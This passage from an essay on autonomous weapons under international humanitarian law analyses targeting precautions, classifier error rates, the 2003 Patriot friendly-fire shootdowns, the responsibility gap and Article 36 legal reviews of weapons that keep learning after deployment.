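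The most convincing answer is probably that illegality becomes apparent when the relevant facts reach anyone responsible for the attack, wherever that person is. The *Tallinn Manual* gives a comparable example: an operator monitoring a computer network before a cyber attack must report any material change to the commander as soon as possible. If the brigade's intelligence officer hears about the aid convoy at noon, the officer must pass on the information, and the crew must recall the munitions if it can, even though they took off at nine.

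If the crew can't recall the munitions, the breach may be the earlier decision to send such munitions over a road where aid convoys were foreseeable. The brigade also can't avoid a breach by staying uninformed. According to the ICRC, attackers must do everything feasible to obtain up-to-date information until the launch and during the attack. Instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution.

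This answer has the advantage of not depending on when an attack begins. The ICRC thinks an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, whereas the United States has said that mere activation might not be an attack at all. On either view, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack can last for the whole flight, because people can cancel an attack that has not begun and suspend one that has.

### Foreseeing every possible strike

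When nobody will be able to correct a mistake after launch, more of the legal assessment has to happen before it. The ICRC says users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL, whoever or whatever may trigger the weapon, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. This test covers proportionality and precautions as well as distinction, so a lawful target is not enough if the munition might hit it outside a crowded clinic.

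To apply the test, the targeting officer needs to know a good deal about the munition. The ICRC mentions how the munition's sensors work, its target profile, and how darkness, bad weather or enemy deception might affect it. Similarly, the ICRC says, the user of a laser-guided bomb has to know that smoke can interfere with the laser. Several experts at the Stockholm workshop thought that users did not need deep technical knowledge of the programming. But the workshop agreed that users should know about the risk of errors and misidentified targets, and how and when they can intervene.

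Users must also judge proportionality for each expected strike separately, unless the strikes are part of a coordinated attack. The ICRC's example is a group of loitering munitions sent against the radars of an air-defence system. Destroying one radar may bring little advantage by itself, but more as part of disabling the whole system. Trucks that happen to use the same road do not form a single target, so the commander would have to justify the expected harm from each strike by the value of destroying that truck.

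Read literally, the test is impossible to pass, because any classifier might mistake almost anything for a truck. The ICRC seems to intend something less strict, since it asks users to account for changes that are *reasonably* foreseeable. Bruun and colleagues find broad agreement that IHL does not demand certainty, and note that it sets no maximum failure rate. States have suggested standards such as "reasonably certain" or "sufficient assurance". A targeting officer cannot determine from these phrases how many mistakes are too many, but a rough calculation can show what the risk depends on.

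### Two hundred vehicles in an hour

The figures in this example are invented. In one hour, 4 military and 196 civilian vehicles use the road. The munitions carry a classifier that detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones as military. The expected numbers of detections are:

- military vehicles: 0.95 × 4 = 3.8
- civilian vehicles: 0.01 × 196 = 1.96

About 34% of the 5.76 vehicles the classifier is expected to flag are civilian. If the brigade has enough munitions to strike every flagged vehicle, it should expect to hit about two civilian vehicles in the hour. If it has only one munition, which dives at the first vehicle flagged, there is roughly a one in three chance that this vehicle is civilian.

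The classifier is right about 99% of civilian vehicles, but it does badly on this road. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many errors. If *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles pass, and the classifier flags a proportion *d* of the military vehicles and *f* of the civilian ones, the civilian share of the vehicles flagged is *fC* / (*dM* + *fC*). Engineers can change *d* and *f*, and attack planners can change *C* by choosing a different road or hour.

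Suppose the targeting officer finds a stretch near the front where the same 4 military vehicles pass but only 10 civilian ones. With the same software, the expected number of civilian vehicles flagged falls to 0.1, and the civilian share falls to 0.1 / 3.9, or about 2.6%. To achieve that share on the busy road, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate almost twentyfold, from 1% to about 0.05%. If the traffic stays the same, leaving the munitions active for six hours instead of one multiplies the expected number of civilian vehicles hit by six, although the share does not change.

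The commander could not lawfully launch the attack on the busy road. The ICRC would call it indiscriminate, since civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The American manual's duty to presume that people and objects are protected supports the same conclusion, because a commander who expects a third of the strikes to hit civilian vehicles has hardly verified the targets.

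The attack on the quieter road is more debatable. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine AWS to places without civilians or civilian objects, which would rule the attack out. Wood would probably compare the attack with the alternatives, since a gun crew firing at the same trucks might harm more people. Under his approach, the brigade would still have to take any further feasible precautions, such as posting an observer who could call off a strike, even if 2.6% seemed acceptable.

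The calculation also depends on assumptions that someone has to check. The 1% may come from tests on vehicles unlike those on this road. If the classifier mistakes one model of bus for a troop carrier, and the local bus company uses that model, errors will be far more frequent than in the tests. The rates must also stay the same after launch, and they may not if the weapon keeps learning.

The number of civilian vehicles, which the intelligence officer supplies, matters just as much as the two percentages the engineers supply. If the officer reports 10 because that was last week's figure, and 196 arrive because a nearby town is evacuating, the civilian share of flagged vehicles rises from 2.6% to 34% without any fault in the weapon. An investigator would have to ask whether the officer could have known about the evacuation, and whether anyone who learned of it could still have stopped the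 munitions.

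## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: responsibility for a strike nobody wanted

Strikes by a highly automated weapon have already led investigators to ask who could have known about an error and who could have stopped it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three coalition airmen. A Patriot battery is a ground unit with a radar, a control station and launchers, used in that war mainly to intercept ballistic missiles. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so it meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Its software sorted radar tracks by criteria that programmers had fixed beforehand, and it did not learn.

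### A Tornado classified as a missile

The Tornado was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No reply came, and the crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

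The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

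The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own.

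The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Altogether the board named eight contributory factors, and several organisations were responsible for them.

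*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation by attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder. The command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

### Two accounts of the F/A-18

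Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to its carrier when a Patriot missile hit it near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. Operators at one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and also took it for a missile. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

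*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and later led a study of the shootdowns for the Army. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. The software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused it to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired. The Patriot missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to White's jet.

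In Central Command's version, people mistakenly ordered an attack, while in Hawley's the officer did not realise he was ordering one. Hawley says an Army board afterwards recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he considered unwarranted, whereas Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

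On either account, nobody wanted to kill White or the Tornado's crew. Sassòli's condition was that people could ensure a weapon would not act against its creators' wishes. The Patriot failed that condition even though it did not learn and had no will of its own. In the Tornado's case, the classification software did not malfunction. The jet met the software's criteria, which also covered aircraft that the people who wrote them did not want to shoot down.

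### Why the crews trusted the system

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily and overlook evidence against it. Hawley considers unwarranted reliance on the system a major contributor to both shootdowns. The general who asked for his study described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley does not attribute this reliance to carelessness, because people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works, and when it fails they need time to understand what is happening.

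The designers had also taken the automatic mode from an earlier system, Safeguard, built to fight off a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. In Iraq, the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas the Patriots were defending. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles and probably destroyed them all. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their eleven targets were on their own side. That was still only one wrongly engaged aircraft for every 20,000 or so sorties. As on the busy road, a very low error rate produced a high share of wrong strikes, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

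The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley doubts that this is enough. He says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that with a poorly trained crew such a system is in practice fully automated. On both nights the Patriot crews had the power to intervene, which would have satisfied a legal rule that only required someone to be able to stop the weapon, but the aircraft were still shot down.

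Bringing people closer to the decision does not end these mistakes either. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the Navy blamed poor joint training and cohesion, and a crew that did not challenge the error forcefully enough. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the case who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. After an American aircraft shot down an F-16 in December 2026, the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

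### If the aircraft had been an airliner

The three airmen killed by friendly fire were members of the armed forces, so their deaths did not in themselves breach the rules protecting civilians. Additional Protocol I also defines attacks as violence against the adversary, so its rules on attacks do not readily fit mistaken fire at an ally.

Suppose instead that the aircraft descending towards Kuwait had been an airliner with a dead transponder, and everything else had been the same. Air-defence missiles have shot down airliners. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines three of these cases alongside the Patriot incidents. In one of them, in 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

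The United States would be the first to answer for the strike, since a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. It might object that the strike resulted from a system failure and was therefore not an act of the state. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, rejects that objection even for weapons that use machine learning. She considers it unquestionable that what such a weapon does is attributable to the state whose forces use it, including strikes the user did not intend. Otherwise, she warns, it would become almost impossible to establish that states had violated IHL when conducting hostilities.

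This settles whose act it was, but a state is responsible only if the act also broke a rule. Many of an attacker's duties are duties of care, such as doing everything feasible to verify a target, and a state that did everything feasible may not have broken any of them. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state that has hit civilians. The families in the airliner case might not need to resolve that dispute. They could argue that the broad criteria, missing IFF codes and absent communications equipment show that the United States failed to take precautions it could have taken, and they would not have to prove that any particular person was guilty.

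States also sometimes agree to pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 with the families of those killed on Flight 655.

### War crimes and the guilty mind

A prosecutor would have a much harder task. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The United States has not joined the statute, so an American crew would be more likely to face an American court-martial, which can also punish carelessness. A crime needs a physical act and a guilty mind. Gaeta argues that the person who uses the weapon always performs the physical act, even when the weapon fails and hits something they did not intend to hit. On this view, the Patriot crew attacked the airliner. But they did not intend to attack civilians, because they thought it was a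 missile.

Some courts have accepted less than full intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have dealt with. A commander might be reckless if they knew that the software could mistake a descending airliner for a missile and that airliners were using the route, but left the batteries in automatic mode anyway. A crew trained to trust the display and given one minute to decide probably would not be. It is doubtful whether the Rome Statute covers recklessness here, given how much knowledge its general rule requires.

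### Command responsibility without a crime

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is also criminally liable for a crime committed by troops under his effective control if he knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or have it punished. A commander who ignores reports that his soldiers are shooting prisoners can go to prison even if he never ordered the shootings.

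This form of liability requires a crime by a subordinate. The law places no duties on a weapon, so it cannot commit a crime that its commander could be guilty of failing to prevent or punish. The commander remains liable under the ordinary rule for crimes by the weapon's operators, such as deliberately sending it against a hospital.

The rule that holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes does not cover weapons, and how much that matters depends on what the commander knew. Suppose an autonomous weapon hits ambulances three nights running, and the commander reads the reports and launches it again. A prosecutor does not need the rule on subordinates, because a commander who uses a weapon knowing that it will hit ambulances can be guilty of a crime himself. Now suppose he received the reports but never read them. If soldiers had been attacking the ambulances deliberately, he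 could be convicted because he should have known. That standard does not apply when the attacker is a weapon, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander himself acted with intent or perhaps recklessness. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore removes one of the few ways to convict a careless commander under international criminal law.

The comparison is limited because the Patriot shootdowns resemble an honest mistake much more than a massacre. Soldiers who hit an ambulance by honest mistake commit no war crime either, so their commander would also escape criminal responsibility.

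### Suing the developer

Developers are even harder to prosecute for war crimes than users. Gaeta points out that a war crime must be connected to a conflict, while programmers usually work in peacetime, with no link to a particular one. She suggests that a court might read Article 36 as imposing a duty on individuals as well as states, which could make a serious failure to check a weapon's legality a crime, though she says this idea still needs testing. She also cites the lawyer Marta Bo, who takes the contrary view that programmers keep considerable control over a weapon through its algorithms and could be guilty if they foresaw the risk of a crime.

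Civil claims do not require a crime, and White's widow, Akiko White, sued Raytheon, the company that makes the Patriot. She argued that it knew the system was misidentifying friendly aircraft and had sold it anyway. Raytheon replied that the Army had known about the system's limitations and accepted them, and that the operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. Raytheon could not prove this without classified evidence, which the Secretary of the Army refused to release. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Stearns (2008) accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets, and dismissed the claim.

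Even in open court, Raytheon could have relied on the government contractor defence. Under American law, a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The defence may be reasonable when the government makes an informed choice to accept a risk. But if a weapon learns in the field, the defence could protect the manufacturer too easily, because the government might have approved a specification that allows the weapon to change, and the manufacturer cannot warn of errors the weapon has not yet learned to make.

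Foreign civilians would fare no better. When relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's air-defence system, an American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. The families of the airliner's passengers would probably have to rely on a payment from the state.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper about learning machines in general. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them controls it. But a machine that learns by interacting with its surroundings will inevitably make mistakes in use that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines and their benefits or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm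 they do.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His premise was that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considered who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and they do not control what it learns later. The commanding officer does not choose the targets, and blaming the officer for them seems less fair the more autonomous the weapon is. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for others to control fully but not responsible enough to be blamed themselves. He concluded that using them would be unethical.

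A common reply is that a person always chose to deploy the weapon. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, says that someone who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon is the criminal and the weapon is the tool. This is clearly true of deliberate crimes, but accidents are harder because responsibility also depends on what the person knew about the weapon. Gaeta notes that a weapon with a high risk of unpredictable behaviour in targeting could be indiscriminate, and so unlawful. An officer who knows of this risk is at fault for launching the weapon, and one who has good evidence of how a weapon performs can be held to account for accepting the remaining risk.

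This answers most of Sparrow's argument, because it blames the officer for taking a gamble, not for choosing the victims. It does not cover cases where everyone took proper care and the weapon still failed unforeseeably. But a guided bomb can fail that way too, if a fin jams, and few people think this makes guided bombs unethical. Sparrow's premise seems too strong if it requires a culprit for every accident. It is more persuasive when many deaths follow from the same hidden fault. Gaeta cites Paul Scharre's warning that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in all identical ones, so a whole fleet could fail together.

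Another reply is that the state is responsible even if no individual is guilty. Cottier wants unlawful strikes to be traceable to the people who designed, made, programmed or deployed the weapon, and ultimately to the state that used it. State responsibility can provide compensation and an official admission of wrongdoing, which the families may care about more than a prison sentence. But it does not fully close the gap, because the state may have broken no rule. States could close the rest by agreeing to pay for all harm from autonomous weapons that looks unlawful, regardless of fault.

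The Patriot shootdowns also suggest that the difficulty of finding a culprit often does not come from learning. Programmers wrote broad criteria, trainers taught crews to trust the system, planners drew the route and an IFF set failed, but none of these alone would necessarily have killed anybody. The British board could explain the Tornado's loss in detail but could not find one person to blame. Blame can be just as hard to assign for any weapon that does not learn in use, if a large organisation builds and operates it.

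### What learning in the field adds

In situ learning makes the difficulty worse because recklessness and negligence both depend on what people could foresee. The Patriot's error was foreseeable. Because the system's criteria were fixed, an engineer could have checked the day before whether a jet descending towards the base would meet them. Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and there had been reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, every commander had reason to suspect every battery with the same software.

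Suppose the batteries had instead adjusted their own criteria after each raid. An Iraqi missile arrives on an unusually shallow path, and one battery's software widens its profile to include such paths. The next night an airliner on a shallow descent fits the profile, which it would not have done a day earlier. Checks made before the war would not have revealed the error. An earlier accident at another battery would also have been a weaker warning, because the two batteries would have learned from different raids and might no longer share the same faults.

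The people in charge could still foresee that the software might change for the worse, which may be enough for negligence on Blycha and colleagues' account. A court could therefore fault the decision to let the weapon keep learning after activation, or the failure to limit what it could learn. A conviction for a war crime would be much less likely, because the people in charge would have known only that the weapon might someday learn something dangerous, not that it would hit an airliner that night.

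Learning can also make an accident harder to investigate. The Royal Air Force's board could identify the broad criteria as a cause because they had not changed since the accident. Investigators of a battery that learns would need a copy of its parameters from the moment it fired, but the weapon might have overwritten them by the time the investigators arrived. Without that copy, they could not tell whether the software was already unsafe when the commander switched it on or became unsafe later, and a fair finding of negligence may depend on this.

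## Legal review of a weapon that keeps learning

States are supposed to find faults like the Patriot's broad criteria before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". If a weapon is lawful only under certain conditions, reviewers must therefore specify those conditions, not just approve or reject the weapon.

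*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Buchan suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist based on these results.

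Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. When reviewing a rifle, they can mostly leave distinction and proportionality to the soldier who aims it. An AWS does part of that soldier's work. McFarland and Assaad (2023) explain in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* that its reviewers must therefore also examine whether an army can follow the targeting rules while relying on the weapon. No treaty specifies how reliable the weapon has to be. Some lawyers would require it to do at least as well as a trained human operator, while others would set the threshold according to what happens when it fails.

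All of this assumes that the weapon in the field is the one the reviewers examined. In this respect, a frozen neural network is easier to review than artillery, because its copies are identical, while shells from the same factory differ slightly. A weapon that learns in the field loses this advantage because its parameters change after launch.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose reviewers show a frozen classifier 3,000 civilian vehicles and it flags none of them as military. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a classifier that fails rarely can get through a test by luck. If it fails with probability *p* on each vehicle, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, the reviewers set this probability to 5%:

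(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A classifier with a failure rate of 0.1% or more has at most about a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without a failure.

On the busy road described earlier, 196 civilian vehicles pass in an hour. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the classifier would flag one of them about every five hours. For evidence of a rate ten times lower, the reviewers would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

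The bound applies only to the tested version under the test conditions. If all the trials took place in summer, they provide little evidence about how the weapon handles vehicles covered in snow. The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 frames from a film of one tractor provide little more evidence than a single trial. Developers can also undermine the result by testing one version after another until one passes. If they try twenty versions that each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, although it is no better than the others.

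### After the weapon updates itself

Now suppose the classifier keeps learning while the weapon is over the road, and an update causes it to mistake a certain model of bus for a troop carrier. These buses make up 2% of the civilian traffic, so the classifier's failure rate is now at least 2%, twenty times the bound, and it will flag about four buses an hour. The reviewers' records are still accurate for the program they reviewed, but the weapon no longer runs that program.

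Even a small update to the parameters can alter the outputs that matter, so somebody has to check, though there may be good reason to expect most outputs to stay the same. To establish the 0.1% bound again, the reviewers would need another 3,000 trials without a failure. An army with 400 drones that each learn from their own experience and update once a day would need 1.2 million trials a day. A shorter test can catch only large errors. With 150 trials and no failures, the bound is 2%.

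The original bound can still partly apply if the system can learn only to hold its fire. Engineers could keep the reviewed classifier frozen and add a second program that learns when to veto a strike but can never order one. The weapon would hit only vehicles it would also have hit using the frozen classifier alone, so its failure rate per civilian vehicle could not rise as long as conditions stayed the same. McFarland and Assaad cite a similar distinction by the weapons lawyer William Boothby, who would accept a system that learns to recognise civilians more reliably but not one that learns to loosen constraints based on targeting law.

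Even vetoes can put civilians at risk. If the learning program wrongly vetoes strikes on military trucks, a munition with one warhead will keep circling, pass more civilian vehicles and become more likely to hit one.

### How predictable is predictable enough?

The law does not require proof that a weapon will never fail, so a learning weapon might pass a review without a numerical bound on its errors. Alan Schuller, a Marine Corps officer who taught at the US Naval War College, proposed a test for such weapons in 2017. According to his summary in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019), the law forbids people to create systems with authority and capabilities so extensive that nobody can reasonably predict whether an army can use them lawfully.

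He uses "capabilities" to mean physical attributes, such as the vehicle, its sensors, its weapons and how long it can loiter. He uses "authority" to mean what the software is allowed to do, which can range from following fixed rules to learning in the field. He thinks legality depends on the combination of capabilities and authority. A system that learns freely but carries no weapon may be harmless, and so may a heavily armed one that can fire only at an incoming torpedo.

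This allows a reviewer to approve a learning weapon by restricting what it can reach. Schuller's example of a promising system is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines, because its surroundings make the legal standards easier to meet. He contrasts goals that people can express in numbers, such as killing no more than five civilians, with goals like "do the right thing", for which programmers can supply only rough numerical substitutes.

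Schuller admits that narrow limits have a military drawback. AI attracts armed forces partly because it can make unpredictable decisions faster than any human, and a system restricted to easily measured tasks may lose that advantage. According to Hua, however, Schuller requires predictability only for behaviour that matters to compliance with IHL. A submarine may therefore learn a route that nobody expected, provided that its choice of targets stays predictable.

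Peter Margulies, another legal scholar, places more weight on what people do after deployment. Under his standard of "dynamic diligence", as Hua describes it, the weapon must prompt human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians, and people must be able to override its learned behaviour at any time. Margulies does not require a person to approve every strike. He treats it as an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or puts them at greater risk, and would not require that input where the machine does the job as well or better.

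He originally proposed dynamic diligence as a form of command responsibility, with the weapon as the subordinate, so it might help when a commander never reads reports that his weapon is hitting ambulances. It is weaker as a safeguard against bad learning, because the weapon has to detect that a setting is risky before it can request help. If it has learned to treat buses as troop carriers, it may classify a street full of buses as a military convoy. Overriding the weapon also requires a working data link and somebody with time to intervene.

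Hua objects to the override itself. In one of her examples, a learning weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, which seems more obviously lawful because it fits a familiar pattern. But some of the facts are different this time, and the result is worse. (The printed example has Y killing fewer than ten civilians, which would make the supervisor right, so Hua must mean more than ten.) She concludes that the duty of constant care would require the army to insulate the weapon from human control in such a case.

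Her worry about supervisors is reasonable. She calls it "reverse automation bias" when people intervene because a machine's sound decision looks strange to them, and she recommends testing a learning weapon with many different operators as well as in different terrain and weather. But her example works only if somebody knows that the weapon's estimate is better than the supervisor's. If the weapon's parameters are frozen, an army might establish this by comparing the two over thousands of simulated attacks. Once the weapon has changed its own parameters, that comparison no longer shows that it deserves more trust than the person overruling it.

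Hua's standard of optimal predictability requires designers to make compliance as likely as they feasibly can, and it faces a similar difficulty. She keeps Schuller's test as the minimum and expects the additional programming to be a small burden, since reinforcement learning systems already maximise a numerical reward.

Hua's main example of such a system is AlphaGo Zero, which improved quickly because it could score each game by the rules of Go. A weapon flying over a road gets no comparable score. Its camera may show that it destroyed a truck, but not that a family was inside. If it learns from the results it can measure, it may become better at destroying trucks without becoming better at sparing civilians. Designers can supply the missing information in a simulator, where they know who is in every vehicle. This is a good argument for training the weapon before deployment, which is also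 when Hua thinks human control could be most meaningful.

### Are learning weapons indiscriminate by nature?

The ICRC is stricter than any of these writers. It argues that a user who cannot understand, predict or explain what an AWS will do can neither direct it at a military objective nor limit its effects, which makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. It adds that machine learning heightens this concern if the weapon's functioning can change after an attack begins, so that it applies force in circumstances and ways the user did not foresee. Such a weapon would be unlawful wherever it was used, and a reviewer could not make it lawful by attaching conditions.

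This argument is stronger against weapons that learn in the field than against opaque weapons in general. Even when engineers can't explain a frozen network's decisions, they can measure its error rate, and a commander can use that figure to decide where the weapon is safe enough to use. If the network keeps learning in the field, the measured error rate may no longer be accurate.

It is less clear that the fault always lies in the weapon's nature. Under the ICRC's own account of the rule, the test is whether an army can use the weapon lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances, and these may be narrow. If Schuller's submarine carries torpedoes that cannot hit surface ships, and its navy sends it only into waters where every submarine is military, its learning is unlikely to endanger civilians. The ICRC's description also does not fit a drone that learns only to save fuel, unless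 that learning changes how the drone applies force. In its summary, the ICRC says more cautiously that the functioning it describes "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate.

SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports broad agreement that an army may struggle to comply with IHL if a weapon's users cannot reasonably predict its effects. States disagree about whether unpredictability can be a ground for prohibiting particular designs, and several argue that it depends on the context. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use these weapons but doesn't justify a blanket conclusion about them. The ICRC wants states to settle the matter with a treaty that bans unpredictable AWS.

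Mariarosaria Taddeo doubts that further research will remove the unpredictability of AI weapons. When she gave evidence in April 2023, the chair of the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) asked whether people could be less cautious if they better understood how these systems work. She replied that it was "quite the contrary", because good knowledge of the technology reveals limits that are "intrinsic to the technology itself". She attributed the unpredictability to the design of AI models, surroundings that developers did not anticipate, and enemies who manipulate the system.

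Taddeo was speaking about AI in general, so her point covers frozen weapons too. An AI weapon could still pass a review, because reviewers can know how often a frozen classifier errs without being able to predict each error, much as gunners know how widely their shells scatter. But her point means that reviewers should not approve a learning weapon in the hope that engineers will eventually be able to foresee everything it does.

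She also proposed a way to monitor weapons after deployment. An army would keep a clone of the fielded system under controlled conditions and compare the two, and it would raise a flag if their behaviour differed too much. She acknowledged that this would be costly and that the flag might come too late to stop a particular weapon, though it could still protect the next one. (Baroness Doocey, a member of the committee, told her that she understood the idea but was not sure she agreed with it.)

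A large difference between the two systems would suggest tampering or unfamiliar surroundings if the weapon were frozen. But if the weapon learns in use, the two should drift apart even when nothing is wrong, because only one of them is gaining experience over the battlefield. The army would need more than the comparison to tell which differences were dangerous.

### When has the weapon become a new one?

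Article 36 applies to new weapons, and lawyers generally agree that a modified weapon can count as new. The ICRC applies this to changes in targeting that result from machine learning. McFarland and Assaad likewise see no obstacle to treating a weapon's changes to itself like changes made by an engineer.

McFarland and Assaad examine the popular proposal that reviewers approve the initial version of a learning weapon, then periodically inspect what it has learned while the army uses it. They point out that Article 36 reviews are meant to be preventive. If reviewers inspect a weapon on the first of each month and it learns to attack buses on the tenth, it can attack them for about three weeks before anyone reviews the change.

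They propose that each review cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. They think that for all but the most tightly constrained systems, it may be technically infeasible to predict at the outset everything the weapon might learn in its service life. Under their proposal, an army could use the weapon for a month only if the reviewers were confident enough that a month's learning would not take it outside what they had approved. Engineers would probably have to restrict the learning to make this possible. A shorter interval makes the learning easier to predict but requires more reviews.

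They also distinguish optimisation from modification. A weapon that locates and shoots targets might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, which improves how it pursues the same goal. In their view, such learning needs no new review if it cannot increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. They would, for example, prevent the weapon from learning to engage targets closer to civilians than the first review considered, even if this would destroy more targets. Learning that changes the kind or degree of risk to civilians would require a new review.

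The distinction is useful to designers but can be hard to apply. Aiming ahead of a vehicle also changes where missed shots land, and on some roads they might hit a bus stop. Somebody has to examine the change to know that it was only an optimisation, which may involve much of the work of a new review. The distinction works best when engineers have built the limit into the weapon beforehand, so that nobody has to classify each change afterwards.

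Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, and rejects continuous review of AI weapons throughout their lives. He says it would be material to convert software that defends a state's own networks into software that attacks the enemy's, but not to make a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. People make both of these changes deliberately. A learning weapon may change materially without anyone noticing, so the army has to keep checking it for material changes, even if it does not call each check a legal review.

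### Freezing, retraining and partial learning

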